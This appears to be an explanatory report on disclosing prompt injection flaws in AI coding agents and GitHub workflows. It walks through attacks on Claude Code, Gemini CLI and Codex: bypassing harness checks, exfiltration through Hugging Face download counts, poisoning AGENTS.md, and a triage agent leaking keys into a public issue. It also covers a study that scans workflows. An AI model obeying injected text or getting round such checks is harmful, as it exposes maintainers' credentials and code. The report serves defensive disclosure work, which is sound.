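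This may be because Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak before announcing it, whereas GitHub was still exploring ways to restrict access to Copilot's credentials. Companies can more easily announce a problem they have solved, but users need the notice more when the problem remains or when they have to act. Microsoft's customers did not have to do anything about EchoLeak, while projects using Anthropic's review action needed to check whether strangers could reach it.

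### Whom an advisory would have helped

According to The Next Web, Guan's main complaint is that users of older versions may never learn they are at risk. This applies more to some products than to others.

As of July 2026, Anthropic had published no numbered releases of the review action. Its example workflow follows the main branch, so projects that copied the example automatically received the change that blocked the command. Projects that had pinned the action to a particular commit kept the old code, although pinning is a sensible precaution. It protects a project when attackers redirect an action's tags, as they did with tj-actions.

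Even so, a CVE might not have alerted them, because the action had no release numbers for a scanner to compare. A CVE record can identify affected software by date instead, but a person would probably have had to read it and check. A prominent notice in Anthropic's repository might have helped as much.

If the new warnings in Google's action are part of the released software, projects on older versions lack them. If they are in a workflow template, existing copies of the template lack them. Either way, a project without the warnings misses only a weak protection. Guan's complaint doesn't apply to Copilot Agent, because GitHub runs it and users cannot stay on an old version.

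Users could have protected themselves without a fix, which is a better reason for an advisory than the argument about old versions. Projects could have stopped strangers from reaching the agent, replaced their keys, and searched old comments and logs for stolen credentials. Guan advises Copilot users to check issues they have already assigned to the agent for hidden comments, which few maintainers would have thought to do before April 2026.

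This also weakens the argument that an advisory is pointless when no version fixes the problem, because users' own precautions matter more when the vendor can't fix a flaw.

The vendors could reply that an advisory about an unfixed flaw also informs attackers. That was a reasonable concern in November 2025, but it became much weaker in December, when Aikido published the general pattern in *PromptPwnd*. The vendors could have used an advisory to tell projects which settings to change without including a working payload. GitHub had the strongest case for a short delay, since it heard about the flaw later and was still looking for a fix.

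### AI companies join the CVE Program

During 2026 the CVE Program involved AI companies more closely. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, then at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had called for this. She has since joined Anthropic as head of vulnerability disclosure and security community, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes.

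Most of this activity concerns flaws that AI finds in other software. More than 700 people registered for a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July. Participants described duplicate reports, false positives and overworked maintainers, but reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme. Infosecurity Magazine cites a forecast of 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. A few dozen more for AI agents would barely change that total, so it is a poor reason for vendors to withhold them.

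The programme has also designed a six-month pilot in which leading AI companies can assign CVEs for flaws they find in other suppliers' products. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, they should not assign one if untrusted input could reach the flaw only in an unsupported installation. Anthropic used the same reasoning to defend its review action, although the pilot's rule does not govern how AI companies treat their own products.

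The restriction makes sense for software such as a laboratory program that nobody would connect to the internet. It would work badly for agents if vendors could declare a common use unsupported after somebody reported a flaw in it. A fairer test would be whether the restriction was prominent when users installed the product and whether the vendor's advertising matched it.

As a new CNA, Anthropic decides first on CVEs for its own products and must answer requests promptly. Since August, a CNA must also offer a way to request a CVE without terms that restrict assigning and publishing it, or lose its right to decide first. This could help researchers who report through bug bounties, as Guan did, if a bounty's terms would otherwise keep them quiet.

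Anthropic can still decide that a prompt injection is not a vulnerability, although a Root can overrule it once the flaw is public. Anthropic and Google later published advisories for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, so they are willing to publish in some cases. In July 2026 the review action's page still carried only the general warning about prompt injection, with no mention of Guan's attack and no advice to check for stolen keys.

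## Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex: fixes made in several rounds and several places

Some of those later advisories came from work by Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee. On 5 August 2026, he presented attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat USA conference. By then Anthropic had made three rounds of fixes, Google had changed how its agent determines what to trust, and OpenAI had rewritten a workflow.

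In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged describes prompt injection as only the delivery mechanism for the attack. The flaws were in the harness, the software that turns a model's requests into commands, file reads and web requests. One part of the harness would label something safe, and a later part would rely on that label while doing something more powerful. For example, a harness might approve a command because it only reads a file, then publish the file's contents.

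### Live repositories or copies

Meged attacked each agent in its vendor's own repository, in the default configuration. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, points out that this stopped the vendors from blaming a user's settings. This holds for Google, since Meged used the configuration Google's documentation recommends for untrusted input. It fits OpenAI less well, because the weakness came from running Codex twice in one job, which OpenAI's staff had set up for their own repository.

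By default, Anthropic's action ignores users without write access to the repository. But according to a Thai-language security bulletin from Cyber Elite (2026), an attack needed only an issue from an account with no such access. The bulletin doesn't explain how the issue got past this check. A maintainer might have invoked the agent on the issue, or the workflow might have been set to accept everyone. The number of other projects at risk depends on which it was.

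It is also unclear whether Meged attacked the live repositories. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's pipeline "handed over secrets", and Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that code ran on vendor-managed runners. Both descriptions suggest live tests, but neither article confirms this or mentions permission. Meged reported his findings through the usual channels, HackerOne and Google's reward programme.

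Dan Lisichkin of Pillar, who reported an overlapping flaw to Google, is much clearer about his own tests. In *My Agentic Trust Issues*, Lisichkin (2026) describes first attacking a live Google repository, google/draco. The repository's triage agent wrote its job's credentials, including a Gemini key, into a public issue. He immediately blanked the issue and reported the leak, and Google deleted the issue. He does not mention asking permission beforehand.

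Lisichkin tested the rest of the attack, which ended with the ability to change Gemini CLI's own code, on copies of two Google workflows in his own organisation. He loosened the agent's instructions in the copy to test what an attacker could do after a successful injection. The live test had already shown that injection worked on the same workflow template. Together the two tests make a convincing case without his having to take over a repository with more than 100,000 stars.

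The live test was still risky, because real credentials were briefly on a public page. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes a more restrained proof. The team broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts through two conventional flaws. To prove they could reach OpenAI's internal code, they had an employee's Codex open a pull request there, which let them avoid reading anything sensitive. The intrusion went much further than Lisichkin's, but the proof exposed no secrets to the public.

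### Three rounds at Anthropic

Claude Code ran 23 checks on shell commands. Meged found that these checks could accept part of a command as harmless text that another program would then run, so an attacker could execute code on the runner. Mitchell (2026), in *Novee to reveal AI agent & Java flaws at Black Hat*, quotes Anthropic's assessment that the exposure could affect the repository token and "any workflow-injected secrets".

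Anthropic responded by removing general shell access. Meged then turned to commands that Claude Code approved automatically because they only read files. Anthropic reportedly replied that this was outside its threat model, but that it would be interested in a way to get data out. He found one in output that the action published by default, and Anthropic blocked that too. The output was apparently the same summary page that RyotaK had reported.

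The third attack used the agent's tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face's site in advance, so the agent could fetch pages there without asking for permission. But anyone can publish on Hugging Face, and the site shows download counts publicly. An attacker could make the agent leak data through those counts without contacting a server the attacker ran.

Only this third flaw is known to have a CVE, CVE-2026-54316. Cyber Elite notes that the first has neither a CVE nor an officially named fixed version, so a maintainer cannot look up which release fixed it. Anthropic published its advisory for the third on 13 June 2026, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316*. On 17 June, the date on GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the advisory reached a database that scanners use. The CVE record followed on 23 June.

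The flaw Meged found affected every version of Claude Code from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. A project that updated to 2.1.128 to fix the flaw Microsoft had reported, and then pinned that version, was therefore still exposed to the one Meged found.

Anthropic rated the flaw 6.0 (medium). The scoring details in OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) show that it assumed the attack needed particular conditions and some unwitting action by a user. Those assumptions are reasonable for a developer working at a desk, but in a workflow that starts whenever a stranger opens an issue, the conditions are always met and no user is involved. The US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw 9.1 on an older version of the scale. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the higher one seems closer to the real danger for public workflows.

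Each patch closed the hole Meged had reported, but it also showed him what Anthropic now treated as safe, and so where to look next. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of careless work. Anthropic paid him in every round, which he thinks was right, but he worries that paying for each bypass separately signals that the problem is solved when the underlying design has not changed.

RyotaK also reported about fifty ways to bypass Claude Code's permission and command controls, according to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*. In October 2026, Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* described how Noma Labs researchers got around Anthropic's first patch for a flaw in the desktop version, before a fuller fix followed. Researchers rarely publish failed attempts, so we can't tell from these cases how often Anthropic's patches hold. But the cases suggest that a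 long list of individually approved actions is hard to make safe one entry at a time.

### Two finders and one advisory at Google

Google published its advisory on 24 April 2026 with the maximum severity score of 10.0. The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers two flaws.

The first concerned how Gemini CLI treated folders. When it ran without a person present, it trusted whatever folder it started in and loaded settings from it. If the folder contained a stranger's pull request, settings in that pull request could run code before the model had received any prompt. The attack worked every time because it didn't depend on the model's response.

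The second concerned the list of commands that a project lets its agent use. Automated jobs often run Gemini CLI in a mode that approves every request, since nobody is there to approve them by hand. In that mode, Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list, so a project that had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed every command.

Google credits both Meged and Lisichkin without specifying who found what. Lisichkin attributes the folder flaw to Meged and the workflow attack to himself. But Help Net Security reports that Meged found the software failing to enforce a restriction the operator had configured, which matches the flaw in the command list. Most likely both men found the command-list flaw independently, and Meged also found the folder flaw.

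Google acknowledged Lisichkin's report on 16 April, the day he sent it, and switched off the vulnerable workflow in several of its repositories the next day. It released the fixed versions a week later. This was Google's second repair to the triage workflow in the Gemini CLI repository. The first followed Aikido's report in 2025.

The text of Google's advisory contained no CVE number. Google's cloud division issued CVE-2026-12537 separately and linked it to the advisory. According to Cyber Elite, this CVE covers the folder flaw, so the flaw that two people found may have no identifier of its own. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) issued an alert about the CVE on 29 June, 66 days after Google's advisory. An administrator who relied on such national alerts would have been unprotected for those two months, unless the update had arrived automatically.

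### From Google's release to a project's next run

Suppose the garden-seed project from the earlier example uses Gemini CLI to sort its issues. It relies on two pieces of Google's software, the agent and run-gemini-cli, the action that installs and starts the agent. Google fixed the agent in version 0.39.1 and the action in version 0.1.22. The project also has a workflow file, which its maintainers copied from Google's example.

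| What has to change | Who must act | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, to 0.39.1 | Google; then any project that pinned an older version | The agent still trusts any folder and ignores the details of the command list |
| run-gemini-cli, to 0.1.22 | Google; then any project that pinned an older version | The project keeps an action that Google lists as vulnerable |
| The folder-trust setting | Each project | The agent doesn't load the project's own settings |
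| The list of allowed commands | Each project | The job may fail without reporting an error |
| Workflows copied from old templates | Each project | Unsafe permissions and triggers stay in place |
| Excess cloud permissions | Whoever runs the project's Google Cloud account | A stolen credential still opens more than the job needs |

If the maintainers never chose a version of Gemini CLI, the action downloads the latest one by default, so the first run after the release uses the fixed agent. But the new version may also break the workflow. The maintainers' list of allowed commands previously had no effect, so the agent may have relied for months on commands that weren't on it, and those no longer work.

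Google warned that some workflows "may fail silently", and The Hacker News (2026) repeated the warning in its April report. In the seed project, a silent failure means that new issues go unlabelled until somebody notices. It is more serious in a project where the agent reviews code for security flaws, because maintainers may assume the code is fine when the agent reports nothing.

A project that pinned an older version keeps working but doesn't get the fixes. It may also pin the action and the agent separately. If the maintainers update the action to 0.1.22 but leave an old version of Gemini CLI in the action's settings, a scanner that checks only the action will miss the vulnerable agent that is still running.

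Gemini CLI now loads a project's settings only if the maintainers have declared the folder trusted by setting a variable called `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`. Google tells projects that handle only trusted input to set it, and projects that handle strangers' input to follow its hardening guidance before setting it. Because both groups add the same line to their workflow, a hurried maintainer can add it, see the job work again and skip the hardening. If the job opens strangers' pull requests, this restores the automatic trust that Google had just removed.

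Gemini CLI now enforces its list of allowed commands, but Lisichkin points out that an agent can still find credentials on the runner if the list includes a general file-reading command. He also recommends stopping GitHub's standard checkout step from saving its token on the runner, the one-line defence that had no downside in the GitInject tests.

Lisichkin traced the spread of the vulnerable pattern to Google's example workflows and best-practices page, and found it in at least eight other Google repositories. Google has since corrected the examples.

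The flaw in the last row of the table became public in August. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how an attacker could have used a public issue to gain editing rights over a Google Cloud project. Google said the project was only a sandbox for sorting issues. But the excessive permission came from a setup script that Google provided with its action, so users who ran the script may have the same permission in their own accounts. Updating Gemini CLI would not remove the permission, because it is a setting in the user's cloud account and stays until an administrator deletes it.

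Anthropic's users also have to keep both Claude Code and its action up to date, and trackr.live warns that updating one does not necessarily fix the other. RyotaK bypassed a permission check in the action. GMO Flatt Security notes that one of the action's two modes verified that a human had started the run, while the other did not. The flaws that Microsoft found, which received CVE-2026-54316, were in Claude Code itself.

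### OpenAI changes its workflow

In OpenAI's Codex repository, one job ran the agent twice on the same copy of the files. The first run handled text from strangers and could write to AGENTS.md, the file of project instructions that Codex loads when it starts. If a stranger's text got into that file, the second run, which had more authority, would load it as the project's own instructions.

OpenAI split the two runs into separate jobs and gave Codex read-only access to the files. Accounts differ on whether it also accepted that the product had a flaw. Witts writes that all the vulnerabilities "have been patched", while Underhill mentions only the workflow and the documentation. According to Cyber Elite, Codex received no CVE or new version for this finding, and Novee says OpenAI believes the sandbox worked as documented. Meged reportedly told a Black Hat audience about one change that would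 count as a product fix, the addition of AGENTS.md to the files that Codex protects.

OpenAI's current guidance is the closest thing to a statement from the company. In it, OpenAI tells users to treat instruction files in a repository as part of the "untrusted input surface" and to run Codex as the last step of a job, because otherwise Codex may leave files that a later, more privileged step uses. OpenAI thus acknowledges the danger but makes users responsible for avoiding it, without conceding that Codex was at fault.

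That position is defensible, since Codex can't easily tell whether the maintainers or an earlier run wrote an instruction file. But other projects that run Codex in two passes get no update or alert. Their maintainers would have to come across the guidance, realise it applies to their workflow and split the job themselves.

### When the first fix may not be the last

Meged waited until Anthropic had fixed all three flaws before publishing. Had he published after the first patch, he would have shown everyone the line of enquiry that led him to the next two. When a patch blocks one attack route but the vendor hasn't changed the underlying design, the finder and vendor would do better to wait until a retest is complete before publishing.

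They can't extend the silence for long, though, because an attacker can study a patch just as Meged did. Advisories also give away details, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) names the website, the tool and the kind of file involved. By 18 June, five days after Anthropic's advisory and seven weeks before Meged's talk, someone had put up a public repository described as a lab for reproducing the flaw. As of early August, neither that flaw nor CVE-2026-12537 was known to have been used in a real attack.

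Lisichkin also found the flaw independently and published his account on 5 May, 11 days after Google's advisory, so Novee's silence until the summer could no longer protect projects that had not updated. Having two independent reports also gave Google good reason to think that an attacker could find the flaw, and therefore to publish an advisory quickly. Lisichkin was less considerate of projects with pinned versions, because he included the commands he had used.

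Embargoes are even harder when several vendors share a design. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* reported eight flaws that let a repository's Git settings run commands through seven coding agents. Four were unpatched at publication. Waiting for the slowest vendor would have left users of all seven agents unaware of the flaws, but publishing exposed users of the agents that had no fix yet.

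The reporter should ideally test a fix before the vendor releases it. Meged in effect tested Anthropic's fixes after each release, when users were already relying on them. Replaying the original attack isn't enough, since all of Anthropic's patches would have passed that test. Meged suggests tracing everything the agent can produce or change to the next component that uses it, and checking whether that component has more power than was assumed when approval was given. A single run can confirm that the original attack no longer works if the flaw involves no model, like the one in Gemini CLI's folder settings, but an attack that has to persuade a model needs many more runs.

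Retesting takes time, and a vendor shouldn't leave a known flaw unpatched while it waits for a perfect fix. Google avoided this problem in its own repositories by switching off the workflow and releasing the new version a week later. It couldn't switch off other people's workflows, so those users would still have been better off with a quick, narrow patch followed by a fuller one than with a long wait.

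A vendor that releases a narrow patch should say that it closes only one route, so that maintainers keep their other defences. Calling the flaw "fixed" encourages them to restore permissions they had taken away. Google was more candid than most vendors about what its update would break and who had to act. But it opened its advisory by saying it was updating its products "to harden workspace trust", and called the old behaviour "potentially risky". A maintainer who read only the first paragraph might not have realised that the flaw had the highest possible severity score.

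Anthropic's wording has a different weakness. Its CVE record states that reliable exploitation required the ability to put untrusted content in front of Claude Code. Anyone with a GitHub account can do this in a public issue-sorting workflow, so the requirement is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Anthropic could have added a sentence naming such workflows, so that the most exposed projects would know the notice applied to them.

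Google's advisory also didn't include advice to replace keys or check the logs of earlier runs. Updating to 0.39.1 protects future runs, but a key stolen before 24 April keeps working until the project revokes it.

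## One flawed pattern in hundreds of projects: the 2026 study of GitHub workflows

When Google corrected its example workflows, projects that had copied them kept the old files. Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for workflows with this kind of flaw and tried to tell the maintainers. Their program checked 13,392 workflows in about 12 minutes on one server, and they judged 496 exploitable. When they wrote up their results in May 2026, maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

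### Following a stranger's text through a workflow

The program, TaintAWI, reads workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, a long-established technique that marks any data an outsider controls as tainted, then follows that data through the code to see whether it reaches somewhere dangerous.

This requires knowing which of an action's settings go into a prompt and which of its outputs contain text from the model. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract this information from the documentation and code of 1,033 actions. In a random sample of 100, its answers matched their own reading for 95.9 percent of the entries. They also checked the most widely used actions by hand.

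For each workflow, TaintAWI traces text such as issue titles, pull-request descriptions, comments and branch names through variables, files and the outputs that one job passes to another. It raises an alert if the text reaches the prompt of an agent with tools. It also treats the model's answer as possibly controlled by whoever influenced the prompt, so it traces the answer too and raises an alert if it reaches a script that changes something, for example by editing an issue or pushing code.

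Last, it drops the paths that a stranger can't use, for instance because the workflow runs only for maintainers. It found a tainted path in 881 workflows. Of these, 362 had an effective guard, and the other 519 became alerts.

TaintAWI would have found only 103 of the 496 cases without following the model's answer, and only 89 without following data from one step or job to the next. Aikido's published rules, which mainly look for outsiders' text placed directly in a prompt, caught 73. This comparison favors TaintAWI because all 496 cases came from its own alerts, so it could not have missed any. When Wang and colleagues sampled 400 alerts raised only by other tools, they found 13 real flaws it had missed. Still, a maintainer who got no alert from Aikido's rules could easily have had a flawed workflow.

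In 419 of the 496 cases, the model's answer reached a later script, so taking tools away from a model does not make a workflow safe. But these cases are easier to fix than those where an attacker hijacks an agent with shell access. Even if an attacker has fooled the model, the script can reject any answer that isn't on a fixed list of labels.

### What "exploitable" meant

Wang and colleagues reviewed all 519 alerts by hand and rejected 23 as false. They asked whether an outsider could get text all the way along the path by opening issues, submitting pull requests or posting comments, without being able to change the workflow or its settings. They do not report running any of the workflows, sending a test prompt to a model or attacking a repository, so "exploitable" means only that they found nothing in the workflow that would stop an attack.

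Wang and colleagues were right not to attack 440 live repositories to check their findings. But some of the 496 cases are probably harmless, and the researchers acknowledge that missing secrets, failing runs or a project's own policies can block an attack. Whether an attack works also depends on the model, as the GitInject tests showed. The reported precision of 95.6 percent measures only how often the researchers agreed with their own program. Testing a few dozen of the workflows on private copies, with throwaway keys, would have given a rough idea of how many attacks work.

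The potential harm also varies. In 307 cases, an attacker might be able to trigger commands or tools. In many others, the worst result would be a wrong label or a misleading comment.

### From 13,392 workflows to 24 accepted or fixed

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Workflows checked, in 10,792 repositories | 13,392 |
| Alerts | 519 |
| Judged exploitable | 496 |
| Previously unknown | 343 |
| Given priority for disclosure | 187 |
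| No private reporting channel | 102 |
| Formally reported | 85 |
| Responses from maintainers | 26 |
| Accepted or fixed | 24 |

Other people had already reported 153 of the cases, but the projects had not fixed them. Among the 343 new cases, Wang and colleagues prioritized repositories with at least one star (a user's bookmark) or one successful workflow run. This was reasonable given limited time, since the 156 cases it left out were mostly in projects that probably nobody uses.

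The 24 successes included 21 fixes and three cases that maintainers had accepted but not yet fixed. The other two responses were acknowledgements from OpenAI and Google. If all 26 responses came from the 85 formal reports, about 31 percent of the reports got a response, though some maintainers may have replied after May. Eleven of the 26 responses concerned very small projects, whose repositories had fewer than ten stars.

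Response times can vary widely. On 11 August 2025, GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's research team, reported code-injection flaws in the workflows of two projects. It records that Weaviate removed its workflow the same day, and that PraisonAI, whose flaw was in a wrapper around Anthropic's agent, took 127 days. Anyone who sends 85 reports should expect a similar spread, so no single publication date will suit every project.

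### Projects without a private channel

More than half of the 187 priority cases had no private channel for reporting the flaw. A volunteer with a small project may never have had a reason to switch on GitHub's private reporting. In these cases, Wang and colleagues held back the technical details and first asked the maintainers to add a security policy or a private way to report. They don't say how many maintainers did so.

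Asking for a private contact was the right first step, but the request usually goes in a public issue, where it can leak information even without details. If a security researcher asks a small project that has only one AI workflow, an attacker can guess which file to read. An attacker who followed the researcher's account could collect a list of such projects. A researcher can reduce this risk by first trying any email address that a maintainer has made public, and by posting public requests only shortly before publication.

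If a maintainer never replies, the researcher could open a public pull request that removes the workflow. This exposes the flaw, but the maintainer can fix it by accepting the change, without studying a report. Opening a public pull request makes sense only as a last resort, and only for a pattern that attackers already know. If nobody merges it, anyone who reads it can still find the flaw.

### The template, the action or hundreds of reports

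GitHub's own action `ai-inference` accounts for 393 of the 496 cases. It sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. It gives the model no tools and doesn't check who triggered the run. GitHub published a tutorial that puts an issue's title and body into the action's prompt, and many projects may have followed it.

Dividing the exploitable cases by the number of workflows that use each action gives very different rates.

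| Action | Workflows | Exploitable | Share | Built-in check on who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| OpenAI's Codex action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Anthropic's base action | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| Google's Gemini action | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |

The two Anthropic actions make the most useful comparison because they run the same agent. The version without a built-in check had about 35 times the rate of exploitable workflows. Part of the gap may come from how projects use each action, since someone who wants to summarise every issue filed by strangers might choose a simpler action than someone who wants help with their own code. But the pattern fits another finding by Wang and colleagues. Of the 881 workflows with a tainted path, 335 had an effective guard supplied by the action,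 while only 56 had one written by the maintainers.

GitHub could therefore try to repair the pattern in its templates, in the action's defaults, or project by project.

GitHub offers projects a collection of ready-made workflows, including one that summarises each new issue. The older version of this template pasted the model's answer directly into a shell command, so an answer with the right punctuation could run as commands. In late February 2026 GitHub changed the template to pass the answer as a variable, which the shell treats as plain text. The change protects only projects that copy the template after that date, and TaintAWI found the old version in 93 workflows. Correcting every copy would still have left about three quarters of the `ai-inference` cases. Even with the new version, an attacker may still be able to control what the summary says.

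GitHub could change the `ai-inference` action so that it won't run for people without write access unless the project opts in. Projects that follow the action's "v1" tag, as copies of the template do, would get the change automatically at their next run. This could fix most of the 393 cases within days.

GitHub made a similar change earlier, on 18 June 2026. The standard action that copies a repository onto a runner now blocks common configurations that fetch a stranger's unreviewed code in a privileged job. GitHub also applied the change to older versions it still supports, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*.

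A stricter default would break some useful workflows, since they are often meant to summarise strangers' issues. Some maintainers would turn the check off without much thought. The medical-imaging tool nnU-Net had in effect done this with Anthropic's action. Its workflow set the list of permitted outsiders to whoever had opened the issue, so everyone passed the check, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-44246 Detail*. A default also misses projects pinned to an old version, and it makes many projects depend on one piece of code. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* describes how outside bots could get past the built-in checks in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions.

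Writing to projects one at a time took a lot of work and produced only 21 recorded fixes. But individual reports can cover a project's own scripts, which the vendor doesn't control, and identify the keys that maintainers need to replace. They can also reach projects with pinned versions.

Changing the default is the best first step, because it reaches the most projects and requires no work from those that never needed to allow outside users. Reporting the flaw to individual projects is worth the effort where an attacker could run commands or steal a publishing credential. Correcting the template takes little work and prevents new cases, so a vendor should do it anyway.

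### What GitHub, Google and OpenAI did

GitHub corrected the template, but Wang and colleagues mention no notice from the company to projects that had copied it. The researchers wrote to the affected projects themselves. In July 2026 GitHub added a check for prompt injection to CodeQL, its code scanner. According to GitHub's documentation, the check looks for users' text in the system prompts of JavaScript and TypeScript programs. For workflow files, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) lists only adjustments to older checks. A similar check for workflows would be valuable, because new versions of CodeQL automatically reach every project that uses GitHub's code scanning.

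GitHub probably stopped more of the flawed workflows by closing a service. By default, `ai-inference` sent its prompts to GitHub Models, which, according to GitHub (2026), closed to every customer on 30 July. A workflow still using that default can no longer get an answer from a model, so an attacker can't exploit it. But the workflow file is still there, and the flaw comes back if a maintainer connects the old prompt and script to another provider. The risk could grow if the replacement is an agent with tools.

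Google's flaw was in an example workflow that sorts issues in batches. The model returned a list of issue numbers and labels, and a script applied the labels. The script checked the labels but didn't check that the issue numbers came from the batch. A stranger could therefore write an issue that got the model to relabel somebody else's issue or pull request. Wang and colleagues reported this through Google's reward programme, and Google corrected the example.

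They found more than 100 workflows based on that example or close variants of it. They judged only 31 workflows using Google's action exploitable, so most of these copies must have been protected in some way or changed enough to be safe. Variants are to be expected, because Google tells users in its setup instructions to download the example files and customise them.

Wang and colleagues also asked Google for a built-in check on who may start the agent. Google responded by updating its guidance. Its *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* recommends that maintainers start reviews by hand and give agents that handle strangers' text as few tools as possible. The guidance and Google's April advisory give slightly different names for the variable that marks a folder as trusted, and setting the wrong one may have no effect. Mistakes like this are likely when every project has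 to make the fix itself.

OpenAI acknowledged the report about the labelling workflow in its Codex repository, but Wang and colleagues did not list the workflow as fixed in May. OpenAI's action already had a check on who could start it, but the company had switched that check off in its own repository.

### Repairing a workflow in private

GitHub has offered private vulnerability reporting since 2022. A maintainer who receives a report can accept it, ask questions or reject it, as GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities* explains. An accepted report becomes a draft advisory, and the reporter stays involved unless someone removes them. From the draft, the maintainer can open a temporary private fork, a hidden copy of the repository where they and the reporter can write the fix.

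Researchers can automate some of this through GitHub's API. According to GitHub, they can use it to file private reports, and GitHub's *Creating temporary private forks via the REST API* (2023) announced that they can also use it to create the forks. This saves time when a researcher has 85 reports to send, but each project needs its own report, and someone there still has to read it.

The private fork is poorly suited to repairing a workflow because automated tests don't run in it. GitHub says this keeps information about the vulnerability secure. Maintainers must also merge all the fork's open pull requests at once, and GitHub doesn't enforce the rules that normally protect the main branch, so a security fix gets less checking than an ordinary change.

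GitHub (2023) planned to let workflows run in these forks and warned that maintainers who can't test a fix may have to release "a fix for the fix". The company later closed that item on its public roadmap, but according to its July 2026 documentation, the tests still did not run.

The limitation matters more here than for an ordinary bug, because maintainers can fully test a workflow only by running it. They can get around the limitation by testing the change in a private, unlinked copy with throwaway credentials, as Aikido did for its attack. In many cases they can instead delete the workflow, which takes a minute and requires no test, and rebuild the automation later.

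A draft advisory also doesn't fit these flaws well. The nnU-Net flaw was in the automation of the project's own repository, not in the software that people install, yet the CVE record lists version 2.4.1 as the fix. Updating nnU-Net doesn't directly protect a hospital researcher who uses it, and another project that copied the workflow gets no alert because its scanner looks for nnU-Net.

### Whom to tell first

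If the researcher tells the projects first, the projects can protect themselves without waiting for the vendor. But fixes in public repositories are visible, and a change described as a fix for prompt injection shows attackers what to look for in other projects. Telling more projects also raises the risk of a leak. If each of 85 projects had an independent one percent chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would be 57 percent (1 − 0.99⁸⁵).

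Telling only the vendor limits how many people know about the flaw, and the vendor can change the default for everyone. However, the vendor may take months to act or decide that the projects are responsible for the flaw. Its fix can also reveal the flaw, as GitHub's public correction of its template could have done.

A defensible order for a pattern that is still secret would be:

1. Tell the vendor privately, with a firm deadline. On the same day, tell the few projects where an attacker could steal publishing credentials or change code, provided they have a private channel. Ask them to switch the workflow off without describing the flaw in the public change. Projects often remove workflows, so this gives little away.
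2. When the vendor is ready, have it change the default and the template together. Send the remaining private reports that day, so that a leak from one of them adds little to what the vendor's change has already revealed.
3. Ask the projects without a private channel for a contact at the same time. Asking earlier would point attackers to them before any protection existed.
4. Within a few days, publish the settings to change and a detection rule, without a working payload or the names of projects that are still exposed. As with Aikido's rules, this also helps private repositories and projects that the researcher never found.

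The vendor can also warn maintainers through the workflow itself, which researchers can't do. Simon Willison, in *GitHub Models is now retired*, describes learning that the service was closing only when his workflow failed and displayed GitHub's message. The vendor's action could likewise stop when it detects a dangerous configuration and show the maintainer what to change. This would reach projects that have no security contact. Because the logs of public repositories are often public, attackers could read the warning too, so the action should stop the dangerous run as well as warn about it.

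Wang and colleagues had less reason to wait for the vendor before publishing, because Aikido had already described the general pattern and named GitHub's action in December 2025. Waiting would have protected very little by then, so a quick public warning was the better choice. The list of vulnerable repositories was still worth keeping private. The study's table of responses gives the repository and file name even for the three cases that maintainers had accepted but not yet fixed. Withholding those names until the repairs were done would have barely weakened the study.

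## What vendors' written rules accept, pay for and refuse

Wang and colleagues found no private reporting channel at more than half of the projects they most wanted to warn. Companies that sell AI products do only somewhat better. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) searched for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36 percent had no public way to report a flaw and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks.

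### What 264 vendors had written down

Piao and colleagues took the vendors from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research company. They looked for policies on the vendors' websites, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and had collected 168 documents by August 2025. Some were detailed bounty rules, while others gave little more than an email address. About 40 percent of the vendors paid for reports.

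Fourteen policies took a position on prompt injection, and ten of them (71 percent) accepted it. Eleven took a position on jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its own safety rules, and three of them (27 percent) accepted them. With so few policies, a change by one vendor would move the prompt injection figure by seven percentage points. Only about 4 percent of all 264 vendors had expressly agreed to accept prompt injection.

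Acceptance also depended on how a policy described the flaw. Policies that mentioned improper access to data accepted it in all nine cases, and those that mentioned bypassing authorisation accepted it in all eight, although a prompt injection can cause either. When vendors explained why they excluded an AI flaw, they most often wrote that it had no demonstrable impact or that the model was behaving as expected. A report about "prompt injection" may therefore be less likely to be accepted than a report of the same attack that begins with the data it exposed.

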